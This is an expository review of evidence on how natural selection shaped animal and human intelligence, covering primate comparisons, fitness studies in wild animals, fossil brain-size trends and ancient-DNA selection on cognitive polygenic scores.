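Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, compared species instead of individuals. They searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools and extracting hidden food. They added an existing collection of reports of deception and corrected for the number of articles published on each species. Across 62 species, all five measures correlated positively, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.74, and a single component accounted for 65% of the variation.

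Species with higher scores on this component also tended to have larger brains and do better in laboratory learning tests. Apes scored well above other primates on average, but Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians (a group that includes lemurs) did not differ significantly from one another. Reader and colleagues concluded that high general intelligence had evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. When they added diet and group size to the analysis, group size contributed almost nothing to the main component. This counts against the theory that social life alone drove the evolution of primate intelligence.

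A general factor found by comparing species need not exist within any one of them. Capuchins may be better than marmosets at both using tools and learning from others, even if the capuchins who are best at using tools are no better than average at learning from others. The component's scores also describe differences between species, so we can't convert them into standard deviations within a single population or into a rate of change per generation.

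Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed both kinds of evidence and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They favour a "cultural intelligence" account, in which young animals acquire the skills they need to survive partly by learning from others. An animal that can learn many skills from its elders gets more use out of a general ability than one that has to discover everything alone. The findings of Reader and colleagues fit this account, since learning from others correlated with all four of their other measures. However, Burkart and colleagues thought researchers still had to show that the statistical factor reflects general intelligence, especially in primates, and they proposed tests for this.

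The sharpest criticism comes from Barton and Barrett (2025), who argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that biologists have borrowed the concept of intelligence from human psychology and looked for more or less of it in other species. In their view, thinking can't be separated from the senses and limbs an animal uses to deal with its surroundings. In the visual system, for example, the first area of the cortex is about half as large in macaques as in humans, but the later visual areas are only 14% as large. These later areas are also involved in attention, working memory and handling numbers, so it is unclear where seeing stops and thinking starts.

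*Heliconius* butterflies feed on pollen and remember routes between distant plants. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, Leadbeater and Thornton's (2025) introduction to the special issue, describes experiments in which these butterflies had better long-term visual memory than related species but were no better at learning smells. The part of the brain involved has expanded greatly, but it handles sights and smells in different circuits, so visual memory can improve without any improvement in learning smells. Someone who measured only the size of this brain region might have expected memory to improve in general.

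Barton and Barrett make a strong case against ranking very different animals on one scale of intelligence. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* likewise recommends comparing specific abilities that researchers can define and measure. But five measures, including ones as different as deception and tool use, correlate across primates, and this needs an explanation. Dexterous hands could be part of it, since they would help with both tools and hidden food, but they would hardly help with deception. The criticism is also weaker within a species, because individuals have much the same eyes, limbs and habitat. Selection can raise a population's average ability whether or not that ability can be compared with that of a very different animal.

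### The 2025 review of fitness studies

*How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), in the same issue, is the fullest review of whether abler animals have higher fitness. The reviewers searched two databases of scientific papers in August 2024. Their broadest search produced 19,967 results, too many to screen, so they used three narrower ones, which gave 2,219 papers. These searches missed several studies the reviewers already knew about, so they added every paper that cited, or was cited by, any of four central papers, which brought the total to 2,865.

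Madden and colleagues included studies in which researchers had measured a named ability in many individuals with an abstract test, such as learning which coloured disc goes with food, and had also recorded survival, reproduction or some substitute for them. The test had to come first, so that its result could not simply reflect the animal's later success. They left out studies of brain size, of whole colonies, and of populations that experimenters had bred for ability. This left 45 studies of 26 species, with 211 comparisons between a test score and a measure of fitness, 153 of them in birds.

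The link between cognitive performance and fitness was not statistically significant in 149 of the 211 comparisons (71%). Better performers had significantly higher fitness in 48 and significantly lower fitness in 14. If ability never affected fitness, about 5% of the comparisons, or 11, would still be significant by chance, split about evenly between positive and negative. Chance alone therefore cannot explain the excess of positive results, even though comparisons from the same study are not independent.

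Selective publication may account for part of the excess. Journals accept significant results more readily, and Madden and colleagues found that significant results became less likely as the number of animals increased. If the links were real, larger studies should have detected them more often. None of the 45 studies had registered its analysis in advance, so researchers could have tried several analyses and reported the ones that worked. The raw counts give little evidence that they did. Links limited to one sex, one age group or animals in a certain condition might be a sign of this practice, but such limits were almost as common among the non-significant results (66%) as among the significant ones (69%).

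Of the 211 comparisons, 147 concerned a specific skill, such as telling two shapes apart, and 47 concerned a broad one, such as problem-solving or innovation. The other 17 used a general score that combined several tests. In the reviewers' statistical model, broad skills were about 26 percentage points more likely than specific ones to show a significant link. The combined scores, which are the closest measure of g, did not differ clearly from either, although the abstract describes the result as a difference between general and specific measures. Broad tasks may show a link more often simply because they draw on many specific skills, any one of which might affect fitness.

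Links with survival were also more common than links with reproduction. The model estimated a 43% chance of a significant result for survival and a 9% chance for reproduction. Reproduction is closer to what natural selection acts on, but the best measures of it in these studies counted the young that an animal raised to independence in a single year. Many of the species breed for several years, so one year's count may be a poor guide to lifetime reproduction. A significant link with survival may also matter little for selection if the survivors do not go on to have more young.

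### What counting results leaves out

Madden and colleagues had planned a formal meta-analysis, which would have averaged the effect sizes. After reading the studies in detail and extracting what figures they could, they doubted that an average would be reliable, so they counted significant and non-significant results instead. This method gives a weak link in 500 animals the same weight as a strong one in 30, and it can't provide the selection differential S in the breeder's equation.

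Counting also treats a link that a study failed to detect as if it didn't exist. A study of 40 animals has only about a 9% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between ability and number of offspring. Yet if offspring numbers vary as much as in the earlier example of human families, a correlation of 0.1 gives an S of 0.07 SD. With a heritability of 0.5, average ability would then rise by 0.035 SD per generation, or a full SD in fewer than 30 generations.

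A gain in cognitive ability of 0.01 SD per generation would need a correlation of about 0.03 between ability and number of offspring. Biologists would have to test nearly 10,000 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 71% of comparisons without a significant link are therefore compatible both with no selection and with selection strong enough to transform a species within a few thousand years.

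### Survival in striped mice and mouse lemurs

Rochais and colleagues tested 143 adult striped mice in a semi-desert reserve in South Africa. They measured how long the mice watched a moving light and whether they could pull lids off food wells and push open a door to escape a box. The mice also had to learn which of two doors was unlocked, relearn this when the doors were switched, and reach food by going round a transparent barrier. The researchers then recorded how long each mouse survived between 1 January and 15 July, a period that includes the dry summer, when food is scarce.

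Mice that did better with the escape box or the barrier survived longer, and so did males that were better at relearning the doors. Mice that opened more lids died sooner. A combined score for all the tests did not predict survival. Rochais and colleagues concluded that selection in this population acts on specific abilities and not on general intelligence.

Their evidence for this is weak. They reported 24 tests of whether performance was linked to survival or whether that link varied with sex, age or body weight. Four were significant, none of them strongly, and about one would be expected by chance. The barrier result came from 31 mice. All but 13 of the 135 mice in the escape box succeeded at every attempt, so the link with survival depends on those 13. The combined score was also a poor measure of general intelligence. It captured 20% of the variation in the six scores, compared with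 an average of 17% for each score if they were unrelated. It mainly reflected lid-opening, and mice that were better at that tended to die earlier.

Fichtel and colleagues tested 198 wild mouse lemurs on problem-solving, spatial memory, self-control and pulling a string to get food. They then tracked survival by trapping the animals almost every month, and counted a lemur as dead if it had not reappeared within 161 days. They found no general factor, so they averaged each animal's results for the 147 lemurs that had taken at least three tests. Lemurs with better averages lived longer. Those that did better on problem-solving or self-control also tended to live longer, but neither association was significant.

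Averaging several unreliable tests cancels out some of the chance errors, so the average can predict survival better than any single test even if the abilities behind the tests are unrelated. Therefore, neither the combined score's success in lemurs nor its seemingly contradictory failure in mice is evidence for or against general intelligence.

The lemur study allows a rough estimate of the strength of selection. The death rate was about 36% higher for each SD of worse performance, after adjusting for weight, age, sex and other differences. If the number of offspring a lemur has after testing is proportional to its remaining lifespan, S is about 0.3 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.56). Nobody has shown that performance on these tests is heritable, but even a heritability of 0.1 would raise the average by 0.03 SD per generation, or 3 SD in 100 generations.

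Lemurs have probably not improved that fast. Studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, and good health may both improve a lemur's test scores and lengthen its life, just as good feeding gave stags larger antlers. Selection for exploration may also work against ability, because lemurs that explored more lived longer but did worse on the tests. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that lemurs can succeed by being either fast and bold or slow and accurate. If the same genes make lemurs bold and inaccurate, selection for boldness would cancel part of the gain in ability.

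### Chickadees, magpies and pheasants

The clearest case of selection on an ability comes from mountain chickadees, small North American birds that store food and retrieve it in winter. In a study by Benjamin Sonnenberg and colleagues, young birds had to remember which of several evenly spaced locations held food. Szabo, Valencia-Aguilar and colleagues (2022) report in *Wild cognition* that birds with better memory were more likely to survive their first winter. Females also invest more in reproduction when their mates have better spatial memory. Leadbeater and Thornton regard this work as the textbook example of harsh environments selecting for spatial learning. The research has continued for almost 30 years and combines studies of behaviour, brains and genes, so it covers heritable variation as well as survival.

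The link between memory and survival in chickadees is convincing because a bird that forgets where it stored its food may starve. But this is evidence of selection for one kind of memory, not for general cognitive ability.

Australian magpies provide the best evidence that selection favours general ability. As Fichtel and colleagues describe, magpies that did well on one of four tasks (two of learning, one of self-control and one of spatial memory) tended to do well on the others, and females with higher general scores had greater reproductive success. Scores also varied with group size, so a bird's group could affect both its scores and its breeding.

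Other birds do not show the same pattern. In male spotted bowerbirds, a general score did not predict reproductive success. In the babblers that Soravia and colleagues studied, females with higher general scores raised fewer young. Age may explain this, since older females did worse on the tests but produced more young. Alternatively, breeding may use resources that would otherwise maintain the birds' cognitive abilities.

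In one study of pheasants, quick learning seemed harmful. Madden and others reared the birds in captivity and taught them to associate a coloured disc with food. They then switched the colours, measured how quickly each bird changed its choice, and released the pheasants into the wild. The birds that were slower to change survived longer.

### When flexible learning pays

Changing behaviour quickly helps an animal only if its environment has really changed. Suppose a good feeding place has food on 80% of visits, an exhausted one never has any, and an animal finds nothing at a place that was good on its last visit. If places become exhausted between visits only 1% of the time, the chance that this one is exhausted is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5%, and the animal should come back. If they become exhausted 30% of the time, the chance is 68%, and it should go elsewhere. The slow pheasants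 may have ignored misleading failures, although they may also have been more cautious in general.

Whether selection favours learning depends partly on how often a fixed response fails. Suppose a fixed response suits the environment in 95% of lifetimes and halves the number of offspring in the other 5%. It then reduces the average number of offspring by 2.5%. Selection favours learning only if the losses from learning, including those from mistakes, time and the energy that brain tissue uses, are smaller than this. If the fixed response failed in 40% of lifetimes, the reduction would be 20%, and selection could favour learning even if those losses were much larger.

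Learning from mistakes also helps only if the animal survives them. A young bird can learn which seeds taste bad by trying them, but a hawk may kill it the first time it makes a mistake. Madden and colleagues had expected weaker links between ability and survival because predators and sudden disasters often kill young animals before they have much chance to learn. Their review found the opposite, perhaps because survival also depends on finding food, avoiding disease and competing with others, which give an animal more chances to learn.

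Flexibility should help striped mice, since droughts and seasonal shortages change where they can find food. Relearning the doors predicted survival only in males, which are more likely than females to leave home and face unfamiliar conditions. The statistical result is fragile, but it is consistent with flexibility helping mice cope with change.

When the same difficult problem recurs in every generation, selection can improve the particular skill that solves it. Chickadees have to find their stored food every winter, and *Heliconius* butterflies have to remember where their flowers are. Leadbeater and Thornton describe a similar case in paper wasps that recognise one another's faces, whose genomes show signs of rapid recent selection for visual processing. Extra memory for smells would be of little use to a butterfly that navigates by sight, and the additional brain tissue would still use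 energy.

Simple learning is often enough to produce behaviour that looks complicated. A gull that tears open a crisp packet can learn that the packet leads to food. Finding a packet then becomes rewarding in itself, and each earlier step can become rewarding in the same way, so the gull doesn't have to plan or remember the sequence. Johan Lind and Anna Jon-And argue in the special issue that such chains could also explain how chimpanzees crack nuts. If they are right, selection for better nut-cracking need not favour a more general ability to reason.

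General ability is most likely to help animals leave more offspring when they meet many kinds of new problem, can survive their mistakes and can use the same mental processes for many tasks. Learning from others should also help, because it lets an animal acquire a skill without making every mistake itself. These conditions may be uncommon, since the species that Reader and colleagues identified as highly intelligent belong to only a few branches of the primate family tree.

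## How the human brain grew

The human brain tripled in volume in about three million years. This averages about 0.0001 SD per generation, a hundred times slower than the 0.01 SD of the earlier examples. Fossils cannot show how fast selection could enlarge the brain, because a slow average may include long pauses and reversals.

### Three million years of skulls

Soft brain tissue seldom fossilises, so palaeontologists measure the space inside the skull instead. *Australopithecus*, an African relative of ours that walked on two legs, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres (cc), roughly a fifth larger than a chimpanzee's. According to DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, this hardly changed between 3.5 and 2 million years ago. Later species generally had larger brains, as in these averages from De Caro (2024), in a commentary on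 *Human brains have shrunk*:

| Group | Average volume | Average age of the skulls | Number of skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* and older species | 445 cc | 2.9 million years | 34 |
| *Homo habilis* and *Homo rudolfensis* | 683 cc | 1.8 million years | 8 |
| *Homo erectus* | 951 cc | 940,000 years | 48 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,238 cc | 380,000 years | 26 |
| Earlier Neanderthals | 1,306 cc | 174,000 years | 12 |
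| Later Neanderthals | 1,459 cc | 62,000 years | 14 |
| *Homo sapiens*, over 23,400 years ago | 1,477 cc | 60,000 years | 62 |
| *Homo sapiens*, recent | 1,341 cc | about 100 years | 10,363 |

Brain growth from 450 to 1,350 cc over 3 million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years, averages 0.0075 cc per generation. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) measures growth in standard deviations (SD), using natural logarithms and taking the SD to be always 10% of the average. On that scale, a threefold increase is ln 3/0.10, or 11 SD, which gives about 0.00009 SD per generation. His own estimate, from 233 skulls covering 3.2 million years, is 0.0001 SD per generation.

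Brain volume is only a rough guide to cognitive ability. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cc, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes its tools as sophisticated. Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) also grew larger bodies over the same three million years, and larger bodies tend to come with larger brains.

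Among living adults, brain volume and intelligence test scores correlate at roughly 0.2 to 0.3. At 0.25, volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores. If we extended this relationship to *Australopithecus*, whose brain was 11 SD smaller than ours, we would predict an IQ of about 60, which some living people have. The gap between its mind and ours was surely larger than that, so the organisation of the brain must have changed as well as its size. We therefore can't convert the rate at which brain volume grew in the fossil record into a rate for g.

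### Growth within species

The average brain size of all hominins can rise even if no species changes. If one species averages 450 cc and another 650 cc, the overall average is 550 cc, and it rises to 650 cc when the first dies out. Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, separated this effect from growth within species. They divided the fossil record into periods of 300,000 years and measured how much brains grew in species present in two successive periods. They attributed the rest of the change to species appearing or disappearing.

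Growth within species accounted for 88% of the total increase in brain size when the skulls were divided into a few species, and 64% when they were divided into more. Most of the rest came from the appearance of larger-brained species of *Homo* and the later disappearance of *Australopithecus* and its heavy-jawed relative *Paranthropus*.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues analyzed 285 skulls, taking body mass into account. Because the dates, body weights and species of many fossils are uncertain, they repeated the analysis with 1,000 possible family trees and 1,000 versions of the data. Within a species, later individuals tended to have larger brains. Once the model included body mass, how recently a species lived had no separate effect on its brain size, and neither did the number of times its lineage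 had split. They conclude that changes within populations explain all the growth in brain size relative to body size.

Both studies are good evidence against the theory that brains grew mainly in brief jumps when new species formed. The exact share of growth that happened within species is less certain, because it depends on how researchers classify the skulls. If the name *Homo erectus* covers two species, and the larger-brained one replaced the other, the replacement will look like growth within a single species.

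Growth within species could still have been uneven. When Gingerich averaged the skulls' volumes over periods of 100,000 years, he found little change from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change again until 700,000, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. DeSilva and colleagues also found that growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago, but they found steady growth after that. Even in the fastest phase, the rate was only about 0.0002 SD per generation. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that long periods without change are too common for social life, or any other process within species, to have driven a smooth increase.

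### Why the average is so slow

If brain volume has a heritability of 0.5, a gain of 0.0001 SD per generation needs a selection differential of only 0.0002 SD. One childless death per 5,000 hominins in each generation would be enough, if those who died had brains 1 SD below average and all the others had equal numbers of offspring. Selection that weak would have had to favor larger brains consistently for 120,000 generations.

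Du and colleagues doubt that selection was so steady. They calculated how much brains should have grown under constant selection of the strength that biologists typically measure in living species. Over t generations, the average grows by a factor of

(1 + eβ)ᵗ

Here β is the percentage gain in fitness from a brain that is 1% larger, and e is evolvability, the additive genetic variance in brain size divided by the square of average brain size. If β is 0.28 and e is 0.00006, brains should have grown by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years, or 11,110 generations. Within species, brains grew more slowly than this in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago.

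Their value of e looks much too low. If the SD is 10% of the average, the total variance is 1% of the square of the average, so an e of 0.00006 implies a heritability of less than 1%. With a heritability of 0.5, e would be 0.005, and the same selection would enlarge the brain by 0.014 SD per generation, about 140 times the fossil rate. This correction strengthens their conclusion that selection of ordinary strength did not push steadily towards larger brains.

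The best brain size instead seems to have risen slowly, with populations staying close to it. Suppose selection closes 1% of the gap between the average and the best size in each generation. If the best size rises by 0.0001 SD per generation, the average rises at the same speed, 0.01 SD behind. If the best size suddenly jumped by 1 SD, the average would rise by 0.01 SD in the next generation. So if the best size did rise slowly, the fossil record reflects the speed of that rise, and the population could have evolved far faster. Frequent reversals in the direction of selection, like those in the Galápagos finches, would also produce a slow average rate.

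Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 SD per generation, about the same as traits in living wild populations. He calculated a rate for each pair of dates in the fossil record and extrapolated from the long intervals between them to a single generation. But differences between individuals can look like rapid evolution. Two skulls from the same unchanging population differ by about 1.1 SD on average, so if they lived 400 generations apart, brain size will appear to have changed by nearly 0.003 SD per generation. When Gingerich averaged the skulls over 100,000-year periods, his estimate for a single generation fell from 0.15 to 0.009 SD, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the direction of change often reversed.

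Chance is another possible explanation. In an effective population of 10,000, with a heritability of 0.5, random drift over 120,000 generations would typically move the average by about 2.4 SD up or down, well short of 11 SD. With an effective population of 1,000, it would typically move the average by nearly 8 SD, so drift might have contributed a lot if the effective population was that small. Du and colleagues note that hominins evolved slowly enough for drift to explain the change, but think drift is unlikely to have produced such a persistent upward trend.

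### What a larger brain costs

The best brain size depends on the drawbacks of brain tissue as well as its benefits. An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest. For someone who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest, the brain uses about 300. If energy use is proportional to volume, a brain 1 SD larger needs another 30 kilocalories a day. That is at most a few mouthfuls of food, but the brain needs it every day, even during famines. If finding the extra food reduced the average number of offspring by 1%, selection would favour the larger brain only if its benefits raised that number by more than 1%.

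In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the "expensive tissue" hypothesis, which holds that a richer diet allowed the hominin gut, which also uses a lot of energy, to become smaller, leaving more energy for the brain. Meat, stone tools and cooking could all have improved the diet, and relatives who shared food or looked after children could have left mothers with more energy. These changes would have made enough energy available for a larger brain, but they do not explain why natural selection favored one.

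A larger brain also makes birth harder, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which also has to work for walking on two legs. A human newborn's brain has less than a third of its adult volume, so most of the growth takes place after birth, while the child depends on adults for food. A long childhood also delays reproduction. If 2% of young people die each year, about 10% will die during a five-year delay, before they can have a child. For selection to favor a larger brain, its benefits have to make up for this loss too.

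### Ecology, rivals and culture

Most explanations of the benefits of a large brain concern finding food, dealing with other members of the group, or learning from them. Biologists usually test these explanations by comparing living species. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* examined 11 features of primate life. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicted brain size more clearly than population density, a rough measure of social demands. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found consistent links between primate brain size and ecology, particularly diet, and some support for a link with social life. In carnivores, the most notable predictor was the size of the area an animal roams.

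These comparisons favour ecological explanations, as does the negligible effect of group size that Reader and colleagues found. But population density is a poor measure of social life, because an animal can have many neighbours and few relationships. It is also unclear whether finding food over long distances led primates to evolve larger brains or larger brains made it possible. Robin Dunbar, who developed the social brain hypothesis, argues that ecology and social life are hard to separate because primates live in groups partly to protect themselves from predators.

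Competition within a group could make the brain size that selection favors rise even in a stable environment. If cleverness helps an individual outwit rivals, then as the group's average rises, an individual must be cleverer to get the same advantage. This would explain a long upward trend, but many other primates also compete in groups, and their brains did not triple in size.

Culture offers a possible explanation for the difference. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) modelled the idea that selection favours larger brains because they can store and use more knowledge, including knowledge learned from others. Co-author Joseph Henrich is a leading proponent of the view that genes and culture evolved together. Someone who can learn 10% more of a group's useful skills gains one extra skill if the group has 10, but 10 extra skills if it has 100. Better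 learners then preserve and add to the group's skills, which increases the benefit of learning for the next generation.

The cultural intelligence hypothesis that Burkart and colleagues favour follows a similar logic but also applies to other animals. In humans, knowledge also accumulates over generations. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that this accumulation can lead to runaway growth of brains and culture under certain conditions, which might explain why such growth has happened so rarely.

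This kind of feedback should make brains grow faster and faster. Püschel and colleagues did find faster growth in later species, and *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* found that growth relative to body size accelerated. But DeSilva and colleagues found that growth slowed 1.5 million years ago. The last 50,000 years are a bigger problem for the theory, because culture changed faster than ever but average brain volume did not increase. The difficulty of birth may have stopped further growth, or people may have relied more on one another's knowledge.

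### Modelling the causes

In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to weigh these causes directly. In their model, a female divides her energy at each age between growing her brain, growing the rest of her body and reproducing. Brain tissue uses energy but gives her skills that help her get more of it. They calculated which pattern of growth leaves the most offspring under different mixtures of four challenges: getting food alone, getting it with others, competing with other individuals, and competing as a group against other groups.

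In González-Forero and Gardner's model, brains and bodies of modern human size evolved when 60% of the challenges were ecological and faced alone, 30% were cooperative and 10% were competition between groups. Competition between individuals was not important. Cooperation tended to reduce brain size, because individuals could rely on the skills of others. Human-sized brains also evolved only if skills kept improving as the brain grew, without rapidly diminishing returns, and González-Forero and Gardner thought culture might have made this possible.

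The percentages show which mixture fits best within the model, and a different assumption about how brain tissue produces skills could change them. If Dunbar is right that groups are a response to ecological problems, the division between ecological and social challenges is also partly arbitrary.

González-Forero (2024) gave a different explanation in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*. He modelled how development evolves and reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species, starting from those of *Australopithecus*. In his model, selection favours females with a larger number of mature ovarian follicles, which release eggs, late in development. Selection does not act directly on brain size, but brains expand because the genetic changes that increase the number of these follicles also make brains larger.

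Lande's equation shows how brain size can increase without direct selection on it. The change per generation is the genetic covariance between brain size and follicle number times the selection on follicle number. With a covariance of 0.3 and selection of 0.0003, both in SD units, the brain grows by about 0.0001 SD per generation. In the new model, a difficult environment and something like cumulative culture create this covariance, whereas in the 2018 account they caused selection for larger brains.

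Large brains are still useful in the model because they supply the skills that provide energy for reproduction. Direct selection, with follicle number held constant, also depends on how the model defines fitness. If large brains helped hominins survive, direct selection would have favoured them too.

*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) proposes choosing between hypotheses by how well models of each reproduce the sizes and growth patterns of real hominins. This is a stricter test than a correlation among living species, but two models with different causes may still fit the same few fossils equally well.

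### The dispute over recent shrinkage

DeSilva and colleagues also found that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They estimated that brains shrank by about 0.01 SD per generation, 50 times the fastest rate at which they had grown. They suggested that people in complex societies no longer needed such large brains because they could rely on written records and other people's knowledge. They cited ants, whose colonies make decisions collectively, as a model for how social life can affect brain size.

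Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the skulls were too unevenly spread over time to support this. More than half of the 987 skulls were about 100 years old, and only 23 were between 1,000 and 5,000 years old. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged brain size over 100-year intervals, they found no significant change 3,000 years ago. They concluded that human brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

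DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that such averaging gives one unusual skull as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled century. They replaced some doubtful data and added skulls from the disputed period. *Homo sapiens* brains from before 11,700 years ago averaged 1,458 cc, 100–150 cc more than brains today. They also noted that researchers had been reporting a decline for almost 90 years.

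De Caro noticed that a group of 25 Algerian skulls from 11,500 years ago was probably about four-fifths male. Men's brains are larger on average, so including these skulls exaggerated the later decline. Without them, he still found a significant fall during the last 5,000 years, but he argued that brains had been shrinking gradually since our species began. His curve fits five averages very closely but explains only 5% of the variation among individual skulls, so it is weak evidence for a decline lasting 300,000 years. Such a long decline also conflicts with Püschel and colleagues' finding that *Homo sapiens* was among the species whose brains grew fastest.

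People today probably have smaller brains than people in the last Ice Age did, since several large datasets show this difference. Finding no sudden change in a few unevenly dated averages is weak evidence that brain size stayed the same. The proposed date for the decline, 3,000 years ago, is much less certain. If brain size fell by 1 SD over 10,000 years, the decline averaged 0.0025 SD per generation, still about 25 times faster than the earlier growth.

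Natural selection may not have caused the decline in brain size. In *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, Stringer attributes part of it to smaller bodies. The anthropologist John Hawks calculated that the fall in body weight explains only about 22 cc, but poor childhood nutrition could have reduced brain size further without any genetic change. Even if the whole decline were genetic, the expected loss would be about 4 IQ points over 10,000 years, or 0.0006 SD per generation, assuming the genetic link between brain volume and test scores is as weak as the observed correlation of 0.25.

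## What ancient DNA shows about the last ten thousand years

Ancient DNA from Europe and the Near East shows that genetic variants associated with higher intelligence test scores today have become more common over the last 10,000 years. A polygenic score that adds them up rose by about 0.74 SD, or 0.002 SD per generation. Natural selection probably caused this rise, though it may have favoured some other trait that the same variants affect.

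*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and from 6,438 living people. The work comes from geneticist David Reich's laboratory at Harvard. An earlier study of the same region, *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (Irving-Pease, Refoyo-Martínez and colleagues, 2024), tested for selection using about 1,000 ancient genomes.

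### Separating selection from migration

A variant can become more common in a region simply because newcomers carry it. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas spread across Europe. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, Reich says they contributed 40–80% of the DNA of later Europeans. Almost every variant changed in frequency at that time, whether or not selection favoured it.

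To separate selection from such events, Akbari and colleagues fitted an equation to each of 9.7 million variants:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + st + g

Here p is the variant's frequency in the population an ancient person belonged to, α is a constant, s is the strength of selection, and t is the date in units of two generations (58 years). If s is 1%, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by about 1% in each unit of time, which raises the variant's frequency from 10% to 38% in 10,000 years.

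The last term, g, accounts for the effects of migration and chance. It uses a relatedness matrix, a table of how similar each person's genome is to everyone else's. People with a lot of steppe ancestry resemble one another across the whole genome, so the model predicts that they will share the variants that were common on the steppe. It estimates a positive s for a variant only if later people carry it more often than their ancestry predicts. Reich compares ancient Europe to an archipelago of small populations, such as one in Britain or Hungary that stayed isolated for a few centuries. If a variant gradually becomes more common in one population after another, selection is the likely reason.

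The raw test statistics were too large, with a median 4.75 times what chance alone should produce, so Akbari and colleagues needed a stricter threshold than usual. Variants with stronger signs of selection also turned up more often in GWAS of living people, until the rate levelled off at about five times the rate for random variants. The researchers set their threshold at that point, judging practically every signal beyond it to be real, and 479 regions of the genome passed. Earlier scans had reported 38 regions outside a group of immune genes, but only 18 of those passed. The researchers attribute most of the failures to population mixture that the older methods had not fully removed.

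The anthropologist John Hawks welcomed the study, which supports his 2007 claim that human evolution has sped up. But he also points out in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that the model assumes constant selection, so it will miss many variants for which selection changed direction. Akbari and colleagues give the example of a variant of the gene *TYK2* that makes tuberculosis much more dangerous. Its frequency rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%.

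### The rise in cognitive scores

For traits that many variants affect, Akbari and colleagues replaced the single variant with each person's polygenic score, y:

y = α + γt + g + e

They measured y in SDs of the scores of living people and t in units of 10,000 years, so γ is the change over 10,000 years, in SDs, that ancestry does not explain. The term e is the residual. They fitted this model to 563 sets of GWAS results and then ran two further tests on each. One used only the direction of each variant's effect. The other tested whether variants with larger effects on a trait also had larger values of s. Forty-four of the 563 passed all three tests.

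| What the score predicts today | Change over 10,000 years, in SDs of the score (± standard error) | Change per generation of 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 ± 0.12 | +0.0021 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 | +0.0018 |
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 | +0.0032 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 ± 0.13 | +0.0025 |
| Light skin | +1.80 ± 0.10 | +0.0052 |
| Body fat | −1.04 ± 0.13 | −0.0030 |
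| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 | −0.0021 |

Most of the rise in the cognitive scores came before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then has been close to zero. The researchers found this by repeating the analysis in overlapping windows of 2,000 years. According to Reich, selection on the intelligence score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at a rate of about 2 SD per 10,000 years, or nearly 0.006 SD per generation. Over those 2,000 years, that rate would account for 0.4 SD, more than half of the total rise.

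The scores rose fastest when towns, states and writing were spreading, which fits poorly with two earlier proposals. Crabtree thought that farming and cities had relaxed selection for intelligence, and DeSilva and colleagues thought that people in complex societies did not need such large brains because they could rely on one another. The conflict with Crabtree is only partial, because his argument concerns rare damaging mutations and the scores are based mainly on common variants.

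Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on the polygenic score for brain volume. The genetic correlation between schooling and brain volume is 0.26, so if selection had acted only on schooling, a rise of 0.63 SD in the schooling score would have raised the brain volume score by at most about 0.16 SD, hardly more than the margin of error. The absence of a downward trend is more informative, because it gives no support to the idea that genetic changes shrank human brains over the same period. However, the score predicts brain volume weakly and could miss such a change.

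### What 0.74 SD means for ability

The table's unit is the SD of a polygenic score, not of ability. Suppose the polygenic score for intelligence explains 5% of the variance in test results, which is within the range for the 2018 scores. Its correlation with the results is √0.05, or 0.22, so people whose polygenic scores differ by 0.74 SD differ on average by 0.17 SD on the test, about 2.5 IQ points. Spread over 345 generations, that is 0.0005 SD per generation.

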